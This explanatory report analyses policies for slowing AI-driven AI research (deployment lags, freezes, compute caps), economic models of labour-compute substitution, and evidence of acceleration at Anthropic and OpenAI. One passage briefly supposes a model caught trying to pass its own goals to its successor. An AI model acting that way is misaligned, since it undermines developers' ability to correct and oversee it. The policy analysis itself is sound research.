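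Two weeks is short compared with the three months or so it typically takes to train a new top model. According to The Straits Times, Amodei argues that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting immediately on the next generation, and says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. A company acting alone has a commercial reason to keep the wait short. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that waited 90 days could lose most of its lead. A law that applied to all of them would largely remove that problem, at least within the United States.

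Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, used its forecasting model to estimate that a 60- to 90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The second delay is longer because more generations of models would have had to wait by then.

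These median estimates are very uncertain, and they assume that every small improvement to a model has to go through the wait. A law that covered only significantly more capable models, as Amodei proposes, would probably gain less time. The modeled gain from the six-week delay in pre-training is only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The gain is small because the company's other research continues during those weeks.

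In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down would provide "an extra year or two" to make AI safer before models reached critical levels of capability. By Lifland's estimates, either wait would provide far less time than that. The 14-day wait is useful mainly because it lets Anthropic practice keeping a model out of some kinds of work while using it for others. Most of any slowdown under Amodei's plan would have to come from the power to extend the wait or from the fifth principle.

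### Waiting for a date or for a safety finding

The fifth principle would make a company wait until it had shown that its model was safe enough, however long that took. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, took a similar position in November 2026. He argued for blocking the internal deployment of models instead of reallocating compute, which Larsen and Dean had proposed that month. According to elifland and romeo, Hubinger mostly had in mind a system based on risk assessments, in which the decision to block a model would depend on how dangerous it seemed.

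The AI Futures Project's August plan shows why a targeted block is appealing. If a company catches its model trying to pass its own goals on to the next model, reducing the company's research compute would help a little, but the company should stop using that model until it has fixed the problem.

Westover has two main objections to relying on decisions about whether each model is safe. The first is that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Companies will be under great pressure to continue, so auditors may approve dangerous models on weak evidence. The second is that even a perfect test of each model could lead companies to slow down too late, which Westover compares to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake only near the edge. Thieves might also steal a company's methods before the company has built a model dangerous enough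 to block.

A fixed lag avoids most of these problems because it begins now and requires no judgement about a particular model's safety. But it ends on schedule even if testers have just found something alarming. The two rules can work together if a company must wait a minimum number of days and then pass a risk assessment, as in Amodei's five principles.

Campaigners had asked for limits on recursive improvement before Amodei published the plan. On 28 September 2026, the Future of Life Institute published *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a response to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling frontier AI. The response calls on countries to press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement immediately, "until the research to make it safe has been done", and credits this demand to the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. It also asks governments to invest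 in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China, and not to shield AI companies from liability.

Brakel doesn't say how companies should limit recursive self-improvement, so a lag, a freeze, a ban or even a compute cap might satisfy the demand. But the limit would last until researchers had solved a problem, which fits a freeze or a ban better than a 14-day lag.

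### Progress by human researchers

Under all of these rules, people would continue to improve algorithms. They made large gains before AI systems could help much, and they would still have as many chips as their companies could buy. As a rough estimate, if AI has nearly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, as METR's finding suggests, a ban would return the company to a little over half its present speed, which was fast enough to produce today's models.

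People who want to stop AI progress will find this inadequate. Amodei doesn't want to stop it, and considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Supporters of a slowdown care most that human researchers don't become more capable each time they finish a model, and that companies can't make a million copies of them. If AI would otherwise come to do nearly all the research, human work would account for a shrinking share of the progress that a freeze or ban prevented.

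A lag offers less protection, because the permitted models keep improving. Once a company has trained a model that can do all of its AI research, a nine-month lag delays the model's use in that research by only nine months. After that, people no longer limit the pace of research, and progress can accelerate again, though more slowly than without the lag.

Compute limits don't stop human researchers from having ideas either. The strictest option in the AI Futures Project's August plan would make companies spend all their compute on serving customers, and the project expects that people would still find ways to run existing models more cheaply. But researchers would have no chips for testing new training methods, whereas under a lag they could run as many experiments as before. This is one reason to use both kinds of limit. elifland and romeo slightly prefer compute caps to lags and freezes,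 but they would combine them if politics allowed, because the cap would slow research immediately and the lag or freeze would add a longer-term brake.

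## Can more research labour make up for scarce computing power?

Supporters of compute caps and supporters of limits on AI research ability disagree about how easily research labour, whether human or AI, can replace compute without slowing the improvement of AI algorithms. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs.

### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for a shortage of the other, as when a farmer who can't find enough workers for the harvest rents a bigger machine. They are complements if each needs the other. If a bus company already has enough drivers for its buses, hiring more won't let it carry more passengers.

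Research labour can partly make up for scarce computing power. A researcher with few chips can think longer about which experiment to run, try it on a smaller model and stop it as soon as it seems to be failing. But testing an idea still takes compute.

Economists use a constant-elasticity formula to put a number on this mixture, and Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

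progress = (0.5 L^p + 0.5 C^p)^(1/p)

L is research labour and C is compute, both measured as multiples of today's amounts, so today's pace of progress is 1. L = 10 could mean ten times as many AI researchers, or the same number working ten times as productively. Both weights are 0.5 on the assumption that a 1% increase in either input would now speed up progress equally. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − p).

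If p is above 0, labour (L) and compute (C) are substitutes, and enough labour can produce any pace of progress on today's chips. If p is below 0, they are complements, and adding labour cannot raise the pace beyond a fixed limit. At p = 0, the formula becomes the square root of L × C, so the pace has no limit, but four times the labour only doubles it.

If p = −0.2 and compute stays at today's level, progress is about 2.8 times as fast as today with ten times the labour, 6 times as fast with a hundred times the labour, and 32 times as fast with unlimited labour.

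Suppose a developer already has a hundred times today's research labour, and a government can cut either its compute to a quarter or its research labour to a tenth. At p = −0.2, the compute cut leaves about 36% of the previous pace and the labour cut leaves about 46%, so the compute cut is the stronger brake. At p = 0, the figures are 50% and 32%, so the labour cut is stronger. The table adds two more values of p and shows how much extra labour the developer would need to regain its previous pace after the compute cut.

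| p | Elasticity | Highest pace on today's chips | Pace left after compute cut | Pace left after labour cut | Labour needed to undo compute cut |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 2 | no limit | 91% | 14% | 1.1 times as much |
| 0 | 1 | no limit | 50% | 32% | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 36% | 46% | about 3,300 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | about 6 | 29% | 62% | no amount is enough |

The fourfold cut in compute and the tenfold cut in labour are only examples. They have equal effects when p is about −0.12, but cuts of other sizes would compare differently. The last column matters more for a brake that has to hold for years. At p = 0.5, a slight improvement in AI researchers cancels the compute cut, while at p = −0.4 no improvement, however large, does.

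AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a research compute cap that counts those chips reduces labour as well as compute. If AI does nearly all the research and both inputs fall to a quarter of their previous level, so does the pace of research, whatever the value of p. If the AI researchers later become ten times as productive, how far the pace recovers depends on p. It rises to 31% of its level before the cap at p = −0.4, 44% at −0.2, 79% at 0 and 220% at 0.5.

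### What four companies bought

The only direct estimate of this elasticity for AI research is based on company spending. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, reason that when chips get cheaper relative to researchers, a company will buy many more chips per researcher if it can easily substitute one for the other, and will otherwise keep the ratio about the same. The elasticity is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute.

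They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all, and did the calculation in two ways.

One version of the estimate counts only the amount of compute. Over the decade, compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose by a larger factor than its relative price fell. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes in this version.

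The other version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. The idea is that a method that works on a small model may fail on a big one, so useful tests have to grow along with the models. If a company's research compute and its largest training run both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies still shifted their spending from staff towards compute, as they would if people couldn't replace the experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

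Whitfill and Wu also calculated wider margins of error to allow for noise in their data. Even with those margins, one estimate stays above 1 and the other stays below it. The disagreement therefore comes mostly from deciding what to count, and more data of the same kind wouldn't resolve it.

The data are weak in any case. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year suggests a very different ratio, with final training runs taking only about a tenth of research compute. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter much if it stayed constant, because the calculation depends on changes over time. But a constant ratio would mean that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed,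 and the experiments version is supposed to measure the effect of that number. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

Their headcounts include staff who do no research, many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites, and they partly guessed which chips each company was using. They also treat all researchers as equally good and assume that AI did none of the work before 2025. At best, the estimates show what happens when a company hires more people, which may be a poor guide to what happens when its AI researchers get smarter.

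The compute version has somewhat better data behind it. The main evidence against it is that accounting for the size of training runs moved the elasticity from 2.58 to about zero. If the compute version were right, the result shouldn't have changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote a year later, calls their findings "inconclusive".

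Experiments could provide better evidence. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) suggests giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each one discovers. It also suggests testing how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, though only a company with enough chips for a frontier training run could do that fully. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the easier alternative of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

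### Davidson's doubts about a hard ceiling

Without good data on AI research, sceptics of a software intelligence explosion have used estimates from the rest of the economy. One study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital, which corresponds to p of about −0.4. If AI research were like manufacturing, an unlimited supply of perfect AI researchers could make progress only about 6 times as fast as today. Economists' estimates of p range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit progress to between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

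Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher ceiling in AI research. The manufacturing studies typically compare workplaces where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands or more. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher. Their median guess was six times faster.

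Davidson's more specific reasons concern what a very large supply of good researchers would do with a fixed stock of chips.

Researchers could test ideas on small models and use the results to predict what would happen on large ones, but small tests can mislead. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements in algorithms helped large models more than small ones, so a researcher who tested only small models would underrate such improvements. Better researchers might learn to predict the effects of scale, but nobody knows how accurate their predictions could become.

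Researchers could use less compute by choosing experiments more carefully, designing each one to answer more questions, and stopping it early once the answer is clear. This would save a lot of compute if companies now waste much of it on bad ideas. A sceptic could still expect the savings to reach a limit, because once every experiment is well chosen, there is no more waste to remove. Ideas also get harder to find, so each new one may take more experiments than the last.

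**Researchers can reduce the compute each experiment needs.** If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. A fixed stock of chips therefore doesn't fix the number of experiments, which undermines the argument for a ceiling.

Sceptics answer this last point with the experiments version of Whitfill and Wu's calculation. Progress may depend on tests near the size of the largest models, and efficiency gains don't allow more of those if companies use every gain to build a more capable model. Davidson replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI compute. Algorithmic progress didn't slow over that period, as it should have if these experiments were a real bottleneck.

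That is a good argument against an elasticity of zero, but a weaker one against a moderate bottleneck, because companies also hired many more researchers during those years. We would expect steady progress with more researchers and fewer large experiments if labour could make up for some of the missing compute, even if each further reduction in compute took more labour to offset.

Davidson also argues that AI research can advance by many routes and needs only one that avoids the bottleneck. AI researchers might, for example, improve the software around a model, or have models generate better training data for their successors. Economists tend to find weaker bottlenecks over longer periods, perhaps because companies reorganise their work around whatever input is plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks, while a manufacturer would take years.

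Some research steps don't get faster with more workers. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats this as a separate bottleneck. Historically, a shortage of researchers and equipment usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing up the work, but that could reverse if AI suddenly provided millions of researchers.

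Davidson concludes that p is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Davidson finds ceilings below 10 times today's pace implausible, and ceilings below 30 times somewhat implausible. This judgement is based on reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and Forethought labels the piece a rough research note. The range includes −0.12, where the two example cuts are equally strong, so even if Davidson is right, a government couldn't use the formula to choose between them.

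Within this range, the value of p matters little for small increases in labour but a great deal for large ones. With a thousand times today's labour, progress is about 10 times as fast at p = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at p = 0. With a hundred thousand times the labour, it is 20 times as fast at p = −0.2 and 316 times as fast at p = 0. Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%, defining such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute within a year on the same hardware.

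### When the loop feeds itself

Even with a high ceiling, an explosion can happen only if each improvement helps researchers enough to make up for the next one being harder to find. That depends on what economists call the return to research, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once.

If AI does the research, a developer whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Progress then accelerates if the return to research is above 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency, and slows if the return is below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues on this basis that this feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns even with fixed hardware.

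This simple test leaves out the compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu work out how it changes when experiments matter too and the compute for them is fixed:

- If labour and compute are substitutes, a return above 1 is still enough.
- If the elasticity is exactly 1, the return has to exceed 1 after you multiply it by labour's share of the work.
- If they are complements, an explosion requires that existing discoveries make new ones so much easier that a fixed team of human researchers could cause an explosion by itself. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

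Sceptics have a strong argument even in the middle case, where there is no ceiling. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending and labour for the other third. Multiplying by a third brings all their central estimates of the return to research below 1. Their figure for language models, for example, falls from about 1.9 to 0.6. On these numbers, the loop would speed up research for a while and then fade.

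If better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments, as Davidson expects, both inputs grow together and you don't have to divide the return by three. Much therefore depends on whether researchers can keep learning from experiments on models of a fixed capability or have to keep testing on bigger ones.

Two economic models from autumn 2026 test the loop with recent data. Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value of p. Nobody knows the right formula for combining people, AI and experiments, they argue, so it is better to measure how much research improves when AI does. They multiply three quantities, and the loop accelerates by itself if the product is above 1:

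return to research × extra research effort per unit of AI capability × extra capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency

One estimate puts the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, so each point has to increase it by about 15%.

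The best available evidence suggests that AI speeds up engineers' work by about 9% for each point a model's score rises. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported working about four times as fast with AI, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by about half, which isn't enough to double efficiency again.

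Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they believe the effect of each point is growing. They therefore conclude that the loop probably isn't self-sustaining yet but could be soon.

Their model also separates bottlenecks that the formula combines: human labour for tasks AI does badly, chips for experiments, chips to run AI researchers, chips for training, and good data. A training cap would restrict only chips for training, while a research compute cap would restrict all three uses of chips.

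Bottlenecks can also make an acceleration temporary. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one. Even if AI makes that step free, the total cost falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, because AI improves fastest at work that is easy to check, such as making code run more efficiently on chips. Some of these improvements have low natural limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

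Better AI also earns more revenue, which the company spends on more chips, creating another feedback loop. A fixed cap on research compute blocks this loop as well, because the company can't use the new chips for research beyond the cap, but limits on AI research ability don't block it. Even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, the two loops together might be strong enough.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents the other model, which covers when AI labour can replace human labour. It divides improvements in AI into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI does per chip on those tasks, and includes doing them better. In the model, an intelligence explosion requires both to improve quickly enough, and neither can make up for the other. With efficiency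 gains alone, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the company gets no additional AI labour.

Tadepalli measures AI capability by how long skilled people take to do the tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Each time that task length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research work that still needed people. On this estimate, the return on capability is 3.45, well above the required 1. The return on efficiency is only 1.07, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, and the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%.

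Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are noisy and come from different periods. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ tenfold, and this uncertainty matters more than all the others combined. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't show that AI researchers could overcome a shortage of it. If experiments are a bottleneck, fewer draws would produce an explosion, and perhaps almost none would if the elasticity is near zero. The model does show that labour may be scarce too, because every AI researcher needs a chip to run on.

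Tadepalli concludes that a government trying to slow AI should aim first at efficiency. In the model, at the central estimate, reducing the return on efficiency by about 6% would prevent an explosion, however fast capability improved. At the top of the plausible range, the reduction would have to be about 60%. A regulator can limit efficiency only indirectly, by limiting the compute or the AI that companies use to improve it.

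### One bottleneck, two conclusions

Some people think that, beyond some point, extra research labour achieves little without extra compute. Some of them conclude that a cap on compute would be a strong brake, while others conclude that AI research doesn't need one.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that progress in algorithms depends on how much compute companies invest. In their model, AI can't set off an explosion through software alone, which is reassuring. Slower growth in compute also slows the growth of AI capability, which is what supporters of caps want.

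A computing bottleneck is a reason for a cap only if AI would otherwise improve too fast for people to handle, even without an intelligence explosion. That is easier to believe while the supply of chips is growing quickly, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If experiments are the bottleneck, the cap has to cover them as well as final training runs.

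Interconnects' sceptical *Lossy self-improvement* argues that AI models will become central to AI development, but that friction will keep each round of improvement from producing a bigger one. It expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. Ho and Whitfill's calculation of returns below 1 gives this view some numerical support.

This shows at most that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely. To conclude that nobody needs a brake, you also have to believe that any pace the chips allow is safe. *Lossy self-improvement* itself predicts "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years. The sceptics' own figure from manufacturing, a ceiling of 6 times today's pace, would at first allow six years of progress in one. That pace wouldn't last on a fixed stock of chips, because ideas would get harder to find, but the ceiling rises whenever companies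 add chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) also expects the loop to fizzle out eventually, but gives about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would first compress more than three years of progress into less than one.

Waiting to see whether the bottleneck is weaker than expected would work only if governments noticed in time to act. Two of the people who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* say in a piece for METR (2026) that the evidence for any one bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

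Early speed-ups would give little warning of a ceiling, because they look much the same with or without one. To double the pace of progress on fixed compute, a company needs 4 times as much research labour at p = 0 (no ceiling) and about 4.5 times as much at p = −0.2 (a ceiling). A researcher at METR (2026) guesses that the real figure is around 3.5. Nobody can measure research productivity at AI companies precisely enough to tell these numbers apart, and by the time the difference was obvious, AI would already be doing far more research than people do now.

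## Evidence from AI companies on labour and computing power

In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speedup came from AI. If so, a government that wants to slow this improvement might do best to restrict the AI. Tadepalli replied that Anthropic had probably also given its researchers much more compute, and that AI accounted for less than half of the speedup.

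### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

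The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The comparison includes models that Anthropic had not released, and these rule out the interpretation that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos came out, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could interpret the data that way.

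The estimate depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Reasonable alternatives give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR settled on "around twice" but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models now solve most of the tasks in some of them, so the scores may be a poor guide to messier work.

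These numbers do not show what caused the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, so the 80% is mostly the effect of people working with AI.

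Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. A government would need this information to choose between the two kinds of limit. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

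Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated", so the cause of faster progress matters. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes two conditions for crossing it. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the plausible cause must be AI doing research, not faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious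 about the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR considers it plausible that these models had crossed an early warning threshold, and agrees with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

### Tadepalli's decomposition

METR ruled out training compute as an explanation, but final training runs probably use only a small share of Anthropic's research compute. The company could therefore have kept its training runs on their previous trend while running far more experiments.

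Tadepalli's reply, published on 28 November, uses a simple formula for progress in algorithms and other software:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A 1% increase in labour, which includes both human and AI work, speeds up progress by about 0.55%, and a 1% increase in research compute speeds it up by about 0.45%. The elasticity of substitution is 1, so more of one input can make up for less of the other, but each further cut takes a larger increase to offset.

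Tadepalli takes the exponents from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, who was responding to a claim that Mythos had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the claim would mean that Anthropic values its AI as much as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt considered that very unlikely. With these exponents, a fourfold gain in labour would make software progress 2.1 times as fast with no extra chips.

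Suppose instead that AI makes Anthropic's researchers twice as productive. They now have twice as many ideas to test, so each additional chip is worth more to them, and the company has a strong incentive to double its research compute too. If it does, progress doubles, because 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied effects can be added, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%. Applying this split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI leaves 44% for AI and 36% for compute. The other 20% is still due to unexplained causes.

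Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives and doesn't measure it. The result is sensitive to that growth. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose software progress doubled while research compute tripled:

compute's share = 0.45 × ln 3 / ln 2 ≈ 71%

Labour then accounts for the other 29% and would have had to grow only 1.4-fold. The table gives the same calculation for other amounts of research compute, with progress doubling in each case.

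| Growth in research compute | Compute's share | Labour's share | Growth in labour |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| none | 0% | 100% | 3.5-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 26% | 74% | 2.5-fold |
| 2-fold | 45% | 55% | 2-fold |
| 3-fold | 71% | 29% | 1.4-fold |

These shares need a careful reading. As ideas get harder to find, a company has to keep adding researchers and chips just to maintain a steady pace of progress, so only growth beyond the earlier trend can explain an acceleration. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If spending was growing just as fast before October 2025, that growth helped produce the old pace as well as the new one. The figures also include the cost of serving customers, so testing Tadepalli's argument would require knowing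 whether research compute in particular began to grow faster.

Cotra's calculation starts from the same finding but leaves out faster growth in compute. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If half of the earlier progress came from each, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total while training compute stayed on trend. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, labour has to grow by the square of that speedup, or four- to ninefold. Ideas have also been getting harder to find at a faster rate, so Cotra guesses that the gain needed today is about tenfold.

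If research compute rose in step with labour, labour need only have increased two- to threefold at the start. The same benchmark scores could therefore have come from a company whose AI has made its staff extraordinarily productive, or from one whose AI is fairly useful and whose researchers have many more chips.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from internal models, which fits Cotra's figure well. Self-reports are weak evidence, however. When Anthropic discussed an earlier staff survey, it cited METR research showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

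### Why Anthropic would buy more chips

METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic added chips only because AI had given its researchers more to test, without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute, so AI would deserve credit for both. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives this as Tadepalli's charitable reading of the 80%. Tadepalli's own split measures how much each input contributed, regardless of why the company added it.

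The interviews give some support to the causal explanation. According to Barlark, one researcher said they were limited only by ideas and compute, and no longer by code. Another said AI lets people try many more experiments at once. Such researchers would naturally ask for more chips.

But Anthropic had other reasons to buy more chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a loop in which revenue pays for compute, and estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year. A company with that much new income could expand its research even if AI had not helped its researchers. Anthropic also has to arrange for data centers well in advance, so it probably planned for some of the chips it used in 2026 before the acceleration began. To the extent that revenue and earlier plans explain the growth in compute, it was a separate cause and METR's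 80% is too high.

The incentive to match labour with compute could also be weaker than Tadepalli assumes. Scaling the two evenly requires each additional chip to cost the same as the last, which is probably false. Anthropic has to buy chips in a tight market or take them from training and customers. If the cost of additional compute rose steeply, the company would add less of it, and AI would get more of the credit.

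Barlark reports Tadepalli's estimate that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold each time the company doubles its research compute. By the formula, the company would then add only about 23% more compute when labour doubled. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold with each doubling.

Anthropic might have been slow to reallocate its chips. For AI to reach 80% in that case, the company would need to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe when compute is so important to the company, and that seems right, although Anthropic's other uses for its chips were also growing quickly.

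Changing the exponents is unlikely to preserve AI's 80% share, because under even scaling AI would keep it only if labour mattered far more than compute. Companies' budgets suggest that compute matters more. Ho and Whitfill estimate that labour takes a third of OpenAI's research spending. If a company spends on each input in proportion to its contribution, that implies an exponent of about 0.33 for labour, and compute would get two thirds of the credit.

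Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours rules that restrict research compute. The decomposition does make such rules look more useful than METR's 80% figure does, but it doesn't show that they work better than limits on AI. In the earlier case, labour and research compute both double. If a government then reversed the increase in compute, research would still be 1.46 times as fast as before the doubling. If it instead limited AI to reverse the increase in labour, and the company kept the chips, research would be nearly as fast, at 1.37 times its old pace. If researchers without AI had no use for the extra chips and the company moved them elsewhere, research would return to its old pace, and the limit on AI would be clearly stronger.

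An episode at OpenAI suggests that researchers would find a use for the chips. On 7 August 2026, the company confined work on its Astra model to more secure systems after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the reinforcement learning compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, while that for other models rose by 17%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall, so the total barely changed.

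OpenAI restricted which model its researchers could train and test, but let them keep using the AI that helped them work. One week is also too short to tell how much progress the redirected experiments produced. Still, a company that had to use older AI for research would probably keep its chips busy, at least for a while.

METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, and Barlark reports that this finding covered compute for experiments. Tadepalli attributes this to Anthropic being able to add research compute when it needs to. A cap on research compute would take that option away, so the finding is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic could progress under one.

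### Where the bottleneck moves

OpenAI's data show that AI labour is growing unevenly. *The jagged frontier*, the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

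Agents still need human help with longer tasks. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. An hour of agent work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of human work, so this ratio doesn't show how much research labour had increased. The typical researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Udinmwen puts the bill for the heaviest users at up to $23,000.

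OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. It rose along with the use of coding agents, which suggests that researchers run more experiments when agents do some of the labour. But OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly over that period, and researchers with more chips would have run more experiments even without the agents.

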